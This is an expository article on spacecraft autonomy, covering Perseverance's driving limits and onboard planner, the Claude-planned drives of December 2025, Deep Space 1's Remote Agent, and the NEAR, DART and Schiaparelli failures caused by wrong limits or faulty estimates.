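The first test was Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees on the way up the crater rim. The ground was so loose that many drives stopped early even with the higher limit, although the slope had looked easy. When the rover drove across the slope, it also slid away from its intended heading, so planners widened the limit on yaw, its rotation to the left or right, for stretches where they had chosen the path themselves. The rover reached firmer ground on the northern side, where rocks showed through the sand, by driving across the slope and sometimes backwards.

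At Midtoya, another site on the rim, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock.

Other limits protect parts that wear out. If a steering motor jams against a rock, its brake may close before the motor has slowed, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor five of these events over the mission. After one motor had three, they stopped all driving for two weeks and changed the motor settings. The changes prevented more of these events, but Maimone and colleagues report that settings introduced for this purpose later caused a different fault by tripping another limit on harmless ground.

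People also decide when the rover may use new features. An update in August 2025 included 14 changes to the driving and localisation software. Engineers could not finish the tests because the full-size test rover on Earth had been missing some of its wheel motors. Managers approved the update but kept the untested features switched off until the tests were complete.

### The 20-metre rule

Perseverance uses visual odometry to measure how far it has moved. The software finds distinctive features in one pair of pictures, looks for them in the next pair and calculates the rover's movement from how their positions have changed. Comparing this movement with the rotation of the wheels reveals slip. Without this comparison, a rover could appear to be making normal progress while its spinning wheels dug it into sand. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

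Visual odometry has worked 99.83% of the time on Perseverance, and the rover normally stops if the software fails repeatedly. In late November 2024, near the top of the crater rim, the rover reached ground with so little visible detail that the software often had nothing to track. It failed 34 times over a 75-metre stretch, which accounts for 42% of all failures since landing. Two drives ended early there, one after 21 failures in 50 metres.

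For the next drive, on 3 December, planners replaced the usual stop with a rule that visual odometry had to succeed at least once every 20 metres. They chose this distance because, according to its mechanical specification, the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. They had also seen from the previous drives that the ground was firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink.

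The failures continued for the first 26 metres of the drive, until the rover reached ground with more detail and visual odometry recovered. At least one measurement presumably succeeded before then, since the rover got beyond 20 metres.

The rover would usually have stopped because measurements were missing, although the actual danger was getting stuck. Once planners knew how much wheel travel it could survive, they could replace the cautious limit with one based on the physical risk. At its usual speed, the rover takes about a quarter of an hour to drive 20 metres. It is normally out of contact while driving, so it had to enforce the limit that planners on Earth chose.

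The specification covers only the danger of getting stuck. Estimating the rover's position from its wheels for 20 metres could also make the location of the marked zones less certain. The rule made sense for one short drive on firm ground that the planners had already studied, but it would be much riskier on Summerland Trail.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity, a small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, also used a camera to track features on the ground. On 18 January 2024 it damaged its rotor blades while landing from its 72nd flight and could not fly again. Verma and colleagues listed the cause as still under investigation. JPL's investigators later concluded that the helicopter had probably found too few features to track over smooth sand and so was moving sideways too fast when it touched down.

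A rover that loses track of its movement can stop and wait for days, but the Ingenuity helicopter had to keep flying until it landed, and it couldn't land safely without a reliable estimate of its speed. Its 72 flights totaled just under 130 minutes, so the average flight lasted less than two minutes, which is less time than a radio signal takes to travel from Mars to Earth.

Planners could relax the rover's limit because they knew from the specification how far its wheels could spin without trapping it. A helicopter has no comparable allowance for drifting sideways near the ground. The same kind of camera-tracking failure that ended the helicopter's mission was only a nuisance for the rover. An aircraft is better protected by avoiding terrain with few visual features or by carrying another way to measure speed.

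### Global Localization

The helicopter's base station on the rover has a commercial processor more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers. Engineers now also use it for Global Localization, which lets the rover find its own position on a map made from orbit. Previously, when the position error grew too large, people had to compare the rover's pictures with the map and send a correction.

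The rover photographs its surroundings and converts the pictures into an overhead view. The software then searches the orbital map for a match. Finding one reduces the position error to about 1 or 2 metres, so the marked zones shrink back almost to their original size and the rover can continue. The aim is to drive more than a kilometre on a single plan.

The processor is not protected against radiation, and its memory has developed faults. Tests found at least 46 bits that could not reliably hold their value. Engineers wrote software to avoid the bad areas of memory. The rover also runs the calculation more than once and accepts the answer only if two runs agree to within a set distance, normally 10 centimetres.

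Maimone and colleagues report that the first complete test took place on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical positions, and the rover adopted the result. A second test on 16 February needed only two runs, which also agreed. According to the paper, no NASA Mars rover had previously used a processor without radiation protection in an onboard safety assessment.

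Comparing runs is a good defence against faulty memory, but not against a mistaken match. If the software matched the wrong patch of ground, it could repeat the mistake on every run because each run uses the same pictures and map. The rover would then treat its position as accurate and put its keep-out zones in the wrong places.

The change also removes a reason for the rover to wait for people. In 2022, the growing error in its estimated position stopped it at the crater gap until planners had checked where it was. With Global Localization, the rover could correct its position itself and keep driving. Two successful tests are encouraging, but they are too few to show how often it might get the position wrong.

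### The drives planned with Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, a generative AI model from Anthropic that can interpret images and text. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude ran on Earth, not on the rover, and chose the waypoints before the team sent the commands. It did not control the rover during the communication delay.

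JPL engineers gave the model high-resolution images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground and from years of driving the rover. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude assembled the route from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised its work. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for earlier Mars rovers.

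The engineers then reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, and the planners divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen these ground-level pictures.

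That correction mattered because Autonav does not detect sand. If a waypoint had led into the ripples, the rover would have had to rely on the marked zones and its slip limit.

The team also ran the commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables in its telemetry, the data a spacecraft reports about its own condition. JPL says this checked that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards. A simulation can reveal only the hazards represented in its model of the ground, so the number of variables does not show how safe the route was.

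#### Who planned which stretch

NASA's map of the demonstration's second drive, on 10 December, *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, shows that Claude's waypoints guided all but the short opening stretch. Human drivers planned that stretch as they normally do, from pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. JPL's description of the demonstration as planning a route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore not true of the whole drive.

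The map also shows keep-in zones around the route, and Autonav could choose paths only inside them. Planners normally draw these zones, but NASA does not state in its caption whether the planners or the model drew them for this drive.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. NASA says the rover's path very closely matched the planned one, which had seven marked waypoints.

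The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route when engineers supply the right data and check the result. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a comparison with human planners on the same terrain, so the drives do not establish whether the model's routes are better or safer. Anthropic, which makes the model, says engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, but two drives are not enough to test that estimate.

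If the estimate is right, people on Earth would have less work. Planners could prepare more drives or spend longer checking difficult ground, but the rover would still have to wait for radio contact, and the signal would take just as long. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, has suggested also putting intelligent systems on board rovers and other craft. That would be a much larger step, because people could no longer correct a decision before the machine acted on it.

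The December drives may still be the only ones planned by a generative model. In August 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) cited only the 2025 test, and Loupia described AI route planning as a tool that NASA was still testing.

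## Onboard planners on Deep Space 1 and Perseverance

An onboard planner makes or revises the schedule on the spacecraft, whereas Claude worked on Earth. NASA first tried this in deep space in May 1999, on the Deep Space 1 probe. Perseverance has used a more restricted planner since October 2023.

### From timed commands to goals

A spacecraft traditionally follows a sequence, a list of commands with a time for each. A team on Earth writes the sequence and checks it against rules such as the limit on power use. The team has to predict how long each activity will take. If an activity ends early, the spacecraft sits idle until the next command is due.

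With goal-based commanding, the team tells the spacecraft what result it wants, and onboard software works out the commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of telling a spacecraft to photograph certain asteroids over the next week and run its engine 90% of the time. The software uses a model of the spacecraft that includes the rules the team would otherwise check on Earth.

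Onboard planning changes the work people do. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes this work for a hypothetical mission to Neptune. Before sending the goals, scientists rank them and the team simulates what the software might do with them. Afterwards, engineers have to reconstruct what the software did and why, because its decisions can hide a fault. For example, the results may look normal if the software works around a failing part.

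### How the Remote Agent worked

The software on Deep Space 1, called the Remote Agent, had three main parts: a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. All three reasoned from models that engineers had written by hand.

One of the planner's goals was to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit. According to its model, this required pictures of asteroids, so the planner obtained a list of suitable ones from the navigation software. It then added the turns needed to point the camera at each asteroid. Another rule prohibited taking pictures while the engine was running, so the planner scheduled the two at different times. When its choices led to a dead end, it backtracked, undoing a choice and trying another.

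Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. The probe was 96 million kilometres from Earth (Muscettola, 2000, *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth*), so a radio round trip took less than 11 minutes. The planner therefore took much longer than the round trip, but it needed neither a radio link nor a team on Earth to write the commands.

The executive broke each task into commands, sent them one at a time and checked their effects. If the camera had to stay on during a task but switched off, the executive tried to switch it on again.

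Livingstone predicted what the sensors should show after each command. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of failures to explain the difference, and then for the least demanding repair. Its models were deliberately coarse. For instance, they might specify that a working device draws current, but not exactly how much. Each component also had an "unknown" failure state, so Livingstone could report a failure that nobody had foreseen.

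The executive could make small repairs without changing the plan, because the plan included some spare time. If no repair worked, it dropped the plan and put the probe in standby while the planner wrote a new plan that allowed for the broken part. A conventional spacecraft would usually go into safe mode and wait for instructions from Earth.

### What it could control

The Remote Agent could control the ion engine, the camera, the probe's orientation and some power switches. Engineers let it turn the probe only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. Two months before the test, managers also required the camera to stay on, because switching it off might affect its temperature, and limited the engine to about 12 hours of running time so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid.

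A single command from Earth or from the probe's ordinary fault protection could shut down the Remote Agent, so a shutdown did not have to wait for a radio signal. Engineers set the thresholds so that the Remote Agent would respond to a fault first. If it did not fix the fault quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and take over.

The team could also choose how much to delegate, from single commands to full planning on board. It intended to start with a 12-hour test in which the Remote Agent would carry out a plan made on Earth. But on 6 May an unrelated fault put the probe into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. Managers then skipped the easier test and went straight to a two-day test with onboard planning. Bernard and colleagues call this decision strong evidence of the managers' confidence, but the managers had also run short of time.

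### The flight test

The two-day test began on 17 May 1999. The planner soon took a different path through its search than it had in rehearsals, which worried the team. Engineers later found that the probe's asteroid list differed from the one they had used on Earth. The planner had been solving a slightly different problem, and its plan was correct.

The team then fed the Remote Agent false readings that made the camera's power switch appear stuck. After the executive failed several times to turn the camera off, the planner produced a new plan that left it on.

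At about 7 the next morning, California time, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned off the engine as planned. The software was still running but had stopped carrying out the plan. Controllers sent it simple commands to collect information about the problem, then ended the test. They estimated that the test had met 70% of its objectives.

The team found the bug that afternoon and wrote a fix. Overnight it designed and rehearsed a six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives. Managers approved the new test but not the fix. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain that the fix had not been tested enough and that the bug was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The team prepared a procedure in case it did.

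On 21 May, the Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the agent restarted an electronics unit, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and detected a thruster stuck off. Livingstone could not determine which of two thruster valves had stuck, but the same change of control mode would work in either case.

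A real problem also occurred that day when a message about the state of the engine never reached the Remote Agent, so its estimate no longer matched the engine's true state. The mismatch was harmless, but nine months later engineers still did not know why the message had gone missing.

The Remote Agent met all its objectives over the two tests. The objectives were to demonstrate capabilities, such as making a new plan after a failure, so meeting them did little to show how reliable the software was. The Remote Agent handled all the simulated faults but could not diagnose either of the two real problems, both of which arose in software.

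### Why testing missed the bug

The executive ran several strands of its program, called threads, at the same time. The bug was a race condition, an error that appears only when threads act in a particular order. Suppose one thread checks for new messages, finds none and goes to sleep until one arrives. If a message arrives after the check but before the thread sleeps, the thread misses it. On Deep Space 1, two threads waited for each other indefinitely. Engineers prevent this with a critical section, a piece of code that other threads cannot interrupt, but the executive lacked one at that point in its code.

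According to Nayak and colleagues, the threads had gone through the same race thousands of times on Earth without a failure. A rare bug could easily go unseen in that many runs. If the threads failed once in every 10,000 races, there would be a 74% chance of completing 3,000 races without a failure. More testing would have been slow, because the most realistic test computers ran in real time and other teams needed them. The team ran ten tests in four weeks on one of these computers.

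The planner's tests had a different gap. The team had chosen scenarios so that every pair of settings occurred together at least once, but this could not reliably reveal problems that depended on three settings. One such problem depended on how long the engine took to start, how long a turn took, and how soon the next pictures were due.

The planner might have to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day test. Late in the project, the team found a better way to choose which of these times to test. They identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests around them. They found two new bugs and calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time from about 0.5% of possible starting points.

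Model checkers offered a more thorough way to find race conditions. These programs examine every order in which the threads of a simplified program can act. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used one on part of the executive in 1997, two years before the flight, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They found five errors, including one with the same pattern as the bug that later stopped the test. The flight bug was in a part of the code they had not checked.

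After the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center looked for the bug without any contact with the engineers who had fixed it. According to slides by Pecheur, one of the researchers, they found it over a weekend.

Model checking also has a weakness, because it examines a simplified copy of the program. In 1997, researchers spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and they acknowledge that they may have left out some errors. For software with this many possible paths, it makes sense to use both methods and still keep an independent way to shut it down.

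### What Perseverance's planner may change

Earlier Mars rovers followed sequences with fixed times for activities, heating and sleep. Engineers allowed generous margins to protect the battery. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the rover Curiosity in which activities ran 28% under their allotments on average. Perseverance's On Board Planner (OBP) lets the rover use some of that margin.

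| What the planner may change | What people decide beforehand |
|---|---|
| When an activity starts | The activities in the plan and the period in which each may run |
| When heating starts and how long it lasts | Which activities need heating |
| When the rover sleeps and wakes | The minimum battery charge and the times for radio contact |
| Whether there are enough resources for an optional activity | Which activities are optional |
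| The order of activities, where the rules leave it open | Which activities depend on others, such as pictures that must follow a drive |

Perseverance's planner is only a partial move to goal-based commanding. The Remote Agent could add a picture or a turn when a goal required it. Perseverance's planner can add heating and time awake, but it cannot add a drive or a picture that people did not put in the plan. A separate system, Autonav, chooses the rover's route.

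### A rescheduling cycle

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, and about once an hour while it is awake. It also reschedules if an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected.

If a drive ends 40 minutes early, the planner schedules the remaining activities in order of priority. For each one, it looks for a time that satisfies the rules and leaves enough battery charge, including the charge needed for heating and for keeping the computer awake. It never backtracks, so once it schedules an activity, the time stays fixed for the rest of that cycle.

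This can produce a worse schedule. For example, the rover might have two hours free, from 11:00 to 13:00, for two one-hour activities that cannot overlap. The more important one can start at 11:00 or 12:00, but the other must start at 11:00. If the planner puts the more important one at 11:00, it has to leave the other out, even though both would fit. Engineers can avoid this by telling the rover to start the more important one at 12:00.

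Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, says Perseverance's planner does not backtrack because of the computing time it would take. The rover's main processor runs at 133 megahertz and must also handle many other tasks. A search that backtracks may have to try a huge number of combinations, and the Remote Agent's planner sometimes ran out of time doing so. Perseverance's planner goes through the list only once, which limits the amount of computation.

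Heating posed a similar problem. A motor takes longer to warm up on a cold morning than in the afternoon, so the heating time depends on when heating starts. But the start time also depends on how long the heating will take. The designers first had the planner search for a start time that fit, then replaced the search with a table lookup that takes a fixed number of steps. They could then show that every part of the planner's calculation has a limit, which proves that the planner always finishes.

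The rover keeps working while the planner calculates, so the planner is not allowed to schedule anything new to start in the next few minutes. A second program, the plan controller, handles activities already due in that period. It can start one early if the rover is idle, or delay one if a motor is still cold. If the delay grows too long, the controller cancels that start and the planner looks for another time.

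The designers considered varying the length of this protected period to match how long each calculation would probably take. That would have made rescheduling more efficient, but they kept the length fixed because the gain did not justify the extra software and testing.

### Two years of tests

Work on Perseverance's planner began in 2016, and the test campaign began in October 2021, after the rover had landed. Engineers could therefore rerun plans the rover had already carried out on Mars, this time with the planner in control. Their main simulator ran six times faster than real time, an advantage the Deep Space 1 team lacked on its most realistic test computers.

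Perseverance's planner can reschedule many times a day, and each new schedule can lead to different ones later, so engineers could not test every outcome. They mostly tested one capability at a time, such as heating or battery use, and tested complete days as a second check. Parjan and Gaines report that this covered 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests. Several important bugs involved heating, which has to continue correctly even when the rover goes to sleep. The rover's software developers, including members of the planner team, also used model checking.

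In July and November 2022, the team tested the planner on the rover's full-size twin on Earth. From May to July 2023, the team ran three limited trials on Mars to demonstrate the planner's basic functions, and in August it ran a final readiness test on the twin. More than 150 staff completed a seven-session course before the planner entered regular use on 5 October 2023.

The staff needed training because flexible plans can go wrong in new ways. If several activities run long, for example, they can push a drive past its latest allowed start time. Engineers now have to notice that risk and set a cutoff time for the earlier activities.

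The team also introduced the planner's abilities in stages. The first version could save energy for later days. A second version, which Parjan and Gaines expected in spring 2024, would also be able to use the saved energy for optional activities the same day.

### Results so far

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, according to Chien. That is about 93% of the days since it entered regular use. It had run 10,688 scheduling cycles, or about 16 per Martian day, and the rover had driven 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores under the planner's control.

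Over more than 300 Martian days, starting in about November 2024, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, according to an informal analysis. These added about 7.7% to the planned work. Under the old method, the rover often heated SHERLOC, an instrument on its arm, beyond its ideal temperature because engineers had assumed colder conditions. The planner can start the heating later if the rover is warmer than expected, which can also improve the measurements.

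These figures come from the planner's developers. The 96% depends partly on how many optional activities people added and how easily those activities fit in. Chien reports "very few" anomalies but gives no number. The long period of regular use is stronger evidence of the planner's safety than of increased rover productivity, since nobody ran the same plans by the old method for comparison.

The team went back to the old method for solar conjunction, but never had to because of a fault. Only one conjunction fell in this period, in November 2023, about five weeks after the planner entered regular use. The rover therefore had less freedom to change its schedule during its longest period without contact, the opposite of latency-adjusted autonomy. Chien does not explain the choice, but it seems sensible for a new planner. A rover waiting out conjunction has little to gain from a flexible schedule,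 and the team could not have corrected a planner mistake for two weeks.

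## NEAR, DART and Schiaparelli: missions on which preset limits failed

An onboard system can follow its instructions exactly and still fail if a limit is wrong or the software misjudges the craft's state relative to that limit. Investigators found such errors on three missions: NEAR, a NASA asteroid probe, in 1998; DART, a NASA craft in Earth orbit, in 2005; and Schiaparelli, an ESA Mars lander, in 2016.

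### NEAR: a normal jolt above the limit

On 20 December 1998, NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to start catching up with the asteroid Eros. The software was set to abort the burn if it measured a sideways acceleration above 0.10 metres per second squared, a sign that the engine might be pushing the craft off course. The engine's usual startup jolt probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared, and the software shut the engine down within a fraction of a second.

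The review board's report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), found that the measurement was correct but the limit was too tight. A similar jolt had appeared in the data from the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but nobody had recognised its significance. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built and operated NEAR, had never flown this type of engine on an earlier spacecraft. The board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during ignition, or at least allowed a higher reading.

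The abort alone need not have done much harm, because controllers had already loaded a backup burn for the next day. NEAR's fallback was a safe mode that would point its solar panels at the Sun and an antenna at Earth. But the commands for an aborted burn did not include the one to switch steering from the thrusters back to the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft by spinning faster or slower.

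The thrusters therefore began the turn and set NEAR rotating at about one degree a second, according to simulations. Twenty-four seconds after the abort, the same list of commands cut power to the thrusters. The wheels took over but could not stop the rotation in time, so NEAR rotated past the Sun. Its signal disappeared 37 seconds after the abort.

NEAR had to fire its thrusters to remove the excess rotation, a maneuver called a momentum dump. The thrusters needed 30 minutes to warm up, and a software error extended this to 37. The thrusters stayed powered for a few seconds after the first dump ended. Because of the missing command, the software used them to turn the spacecraft back towards the Sun, which added more rotation. The second dump then ran past its five-minute limit, and a protective rule switched control to a backup computer.

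That switch restored the wheels. In simulations NEAR then recovered quickly, but in flight it kept dumping momentum. After the protective rule had switched computers five times, its maximum, it stopped limiting the dumps. One of the later dumps lasted more than 1,000 seconds. In all, NEAR carried out 15 dumps and used 29 kilograms of fuel, enough to change its speed by 96 metres a second.

The rule limited how often the software could switch computers, but nothing limited how much fuel it could use in total. A fuel limit would have protected the rest of the mission, although it might also have stopped a momentum dump that NEAR needed to survive.

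#### What people could do

The one-way light time was 20 minutes 42 seconds, so even an immediate command from Earth would have arrived more than 41 minutes after the abort, during the first dump. Most of the fuel was probably used over the next seven hours, so controllers would still have had time to help if the radio link had worked. But NEAR was silent for 27 hours, and that wait mattered more than the light time. CNEOS's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998), a log from NASA's centre for near-Earth objects, records that controllers initially expected to find the spacecraft in safe mode.

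NEAR eventually stabilised itself without help. The team identified the cause of the abort within two days. A new burn on 3 January put NEAR on course to reach Eros in February 2000, 13 months late and with about a third of the fuel it would otherwise have had. It then orbited the asteroid for a year (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*).

#### What the board found

Investigators ran more than 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but the board never fully explained the long recovery. Falling battery voltage had switched off the data recorders about an hour after the abort and erased their contents.

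The first loss of control had a much clearer cause, which was a command missing from a command list. The team had simulated the planned burn but not an aborted one. When engineers later simulated aborts, the faulty list caused trouble every time. The version used in 1997 had included the command, and the board could not establish when or why it had disappeared. Hoffman and colleagues thought that without this error, NEAR could probably have made a backup burn and reached orbit on schedule.

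The board also found NEAR's safe modes too complex, with control passing between several computers. A fallback has to work when something has already gone wrong, so it should depend on as few other systems as possible.

### DART: a monitor with the same error as the navigation

The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, or DART, was a 24-hour mission to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre near it without help from the ground. (NASA's later DART probe, which deliberately struck an asteroid, is unrelated.) DART was in Earth orbit, so signal delay was no obstacle, but its designers gave it no means of receiving commands. They considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

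After DART launched on 15 April 2005, operators noticed problems with its navigation and then saw it using far more fuel than expected. They had no way to correct either problem or stop the spacecraft. Operators of a Mars spacecraft can send a stop command, but the distance sometimes means it arrives too late.

#### How the position estimate went wrong

DART's software continually estimated the craft's position and speed and compared these estimates with measurements from GPS and other sensors. If the estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's measurements. That receiver's speed measurement was off by about 0.6 metres a second. An error of that size would put the position wrong by 108 metres if left uncorrected for three minutes.

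The software should have corrected the error as new measurements arrived, but one setting gave too much weight to its own estimate. The estimate drifted until the software reset it, about every three minutes throughout the mission. DART kept firing its thrusters to correct path errors caused by the faulty estimate.

Before launch, the team knew about the receiver's error but never installed the fix. Its simulations assumed that the receiver measured speed perfectly. Engineers changed the setting late in development without adequate tests, and investigators later showed that the original value would have broken the cycle. The software was required to tolerate a speed error of up to 2 metres a second, more than three times the actual error.

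#### Why collision avoidance could not help

DART's laser-based sensor could have measured the distance to MUBLCOM accurately at close range. The software would switch on this function only after DART passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, located 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, and the function stayed off. The sensor still supplied the direction to MUBLCOM, so DART could steer straight at the satellite without knowing how far away it was.

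DART had a collision-avoidance function, but it used the same position and speed estimates as the navigation system. It activated 1 minute 23 seconds before the collision and could not take effective action. When DART hit MUBLCOM, it was approaching at 1.5 metres a second, but its navigation software estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres a second. By those estimates, DART would have been within a preset limit that required it to stay at least 50 metres from MUBLCOM.

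The collision happened less than 11 hours into the mission. Almost four minutes later, DART began its planned departure because its software had also wrongly calculated that it was nearly out of fuel, when about 30% remained. MUBLCOM suffered no significant damage, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations.

Investigators found that the project's failure analysis had considered sensors that stopped working completely, but not sensors that kept working badly. They recommended that future craft of this kind detect collisions with sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors. Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that there was "not one single cause" (SpaceNews, 2006). Removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the failure, so an independent distance measurement might have prevented the collision even if all the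 navigation errors had remained.

### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli, a test lander for a later ESA mission, entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016 and reached the ground about five minutes later. The descent took less time than the shortest radio round trip to Mars, so nobody on Earth could have intervened.

The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres an hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander swung beneath it so fast that one of its rotation sensors saturated, meaning it reached the highest value it could measure. The sensor then sent a warning flag. While the flag was on, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

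According to *ExoMars 2016*, the inquiry's public report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the project believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had checked this when accepting the sensor. At an assumed rate of 200 degrees a second, 15 milliseconds would add an error of at most 3 degrees. The flag stayed on long enough to produce an error of about 165 degrees, so the software estimated that Schiaparelli was hanging almost upside down.

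| Time after the parachute opened | What happened |
|---|---|
| 40 s | The lander dropped its front heat shield |
| 56 s | The radar switched on and began measuring distance correctly |
| 83 s | The software accepted the radar data despite a failed consistency check |
| 86 s | The lander released its parachute |
| 88 s | The engines started |
| 91 s | The engines stopped at an altitude of about 3.7 km |
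| 125 s | Schiaparelli hit the ground at about 150 m/s |

#### The calculation

The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam. To turn this into an altitude, the software used the lander's estimated tilt:

**altitude = radar distance × cos(tilt)**

When a lander hangs straight down, the cosine of its tilt is 1 and its altitude equals the measured distance. At a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97. If the radar measures 3.7 kilometres straight down, the formula then gives a position about 3.6 kilometres below the surface.

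The parachute release depended on the altitude being below a calculated limit, and a negative altitude always met that condition. The engines were to stop when the lander's combined energy from height and speed fell below a threshold. For each kilogram of the lander, that energy is

**energy = g × altitude + ½ × speed²**

where g is the strength of gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars. At an altitude of minus 3.6 kilometres, the first term is about −13,000 joules. Even at the 150 metres a second at which Schiaparelli later hit the ground, the second adds only 11,250, so the total would still be negative. The software stopped the engines as soon as their minimum running time of three seconds allowed.

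#### The check that would have caught it

A simple check for negative altitudes would have exposed the error. The inquiry recommended this check and another for impossible jumps, such as a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below the surface in one second. The software could also have checked its tilt estimate against the radar, which could not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had been almost upside down.

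Schiaparelli's software checked whether the radar and the motion sensors agreed, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that a failure would mean a faulty radar, but they had also reasoned that landing without the radar was impossible, so the software used the radar's readings anyway. It did not check its estimate of the lander's tilt, which was the source of the error.

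Rejecting the altitude would not have saved the lander by itself, because it still had to release its parachute and start its engines at the right time. The inquiry believed the lander could have landed with the equipment on board, for instance by using the radar to work out its tilt, but its designers had not given it a landing mode for that situation.

The inquiry also blamed the parachute simulations, which left out changes in the parachute's open area. Those changes alone could explain the rapid rotation. Later simulations by NASA and JPL with a more detailed model produced many cases in which the sensor would saturate. Tolker-Nielsen notes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The project might then never have discovered its other errors.

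### Perseverance's landing

People have always had to delegate Mars landings entirely to the onboard system, as *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) points out. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, its signal took longer to reach Earth than the descent lasted, so the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes by the time controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere.

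Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater, which mission planners had once considered too dangerous. The crater contained cliffs, rocks and dune fields in which the rover could have become trapped. Planners mapped these hazards from orbital pictures before launch, and the lander used the map to choose where to touch down. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) describes a vision system that finds the lander's position and a separate program that selects a safe target.

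The vision system uses terrain-relative navigation, which compares pictures taken during the descent with a stored map, much as OSIRIS-REx did at Bennu. It can start at an altitude of 4,200 metres and correct an initial position error of up to 3.2 kilometres. JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* describes two stages. The software first estimates the lander's rough position by matching 15 landmarks across three pictures to a coarse map. It then matches up to 150 landmarks in each picture to a finer map and combines the results with motion measurements, which reduces the position error to less than 40 metres.

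The other program then chooses the safest target the lander can reach with its remaining fuel. Perseverance landed 5 metres from its target, within the 60 metres the mission allowed.

The software estimated the lander's position from many landmarks and could reject matches that disagreed with the rest. Johnson (2021), who led the vision system's development, states in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* that the lander could still land without terrain-relative navigation. It would have used Curiosity's landing system, but without a map to steer it away from the hazards. Johnson also lists the conditions in which the vision system could operate, including a tilt below 45 degrees and a rotation rate below 50 degrees a second.

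The engineers tested the vision system over real terrain, on benches with flight hardware, and in simulations that went beyond normal conditions. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* also describes preparations in December 2014 for a test on a rocket that takes off and lands vertically.

Perseverance had a way to land if its vision system failed, whereas Schiaparelli's software had no alternative to the altitude it had calculated. Perseverance still might not have survived the same sensor fault, because its vision system also used an estimate of the lander's tilt, and a large error in that estimate could have affected the rest of the landing system too.

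### Four ways an envelope fails

A preset limit protects a spacecraft only if people set it correctly, the software accurately estimates how close the craft is to it, and the response it triggers works. A monitor meant to catch errors in that estimate needs information that does not contain the same errors. NEAR, DART and Schiaparelli each failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

| What failed | NEAR | DART | Schiaparelli |
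|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | The abort limit was below the engine's normal jolt | The sphere for switching on distance measurement was too small | Not a main cause |
| The estimate | A wheel-speed error delayed recovery | The software misjudged position and speed | The software misjudged tilt and therefore altitude |
| The fallback | Nobody had simulated the abort commands | Not a main cause | The software used the altitude even after a check had failed |
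| The monitor's independence | Not a main cause | Collision avoidance used the navigation estimate | The consistency check relied on the faulty tilt |

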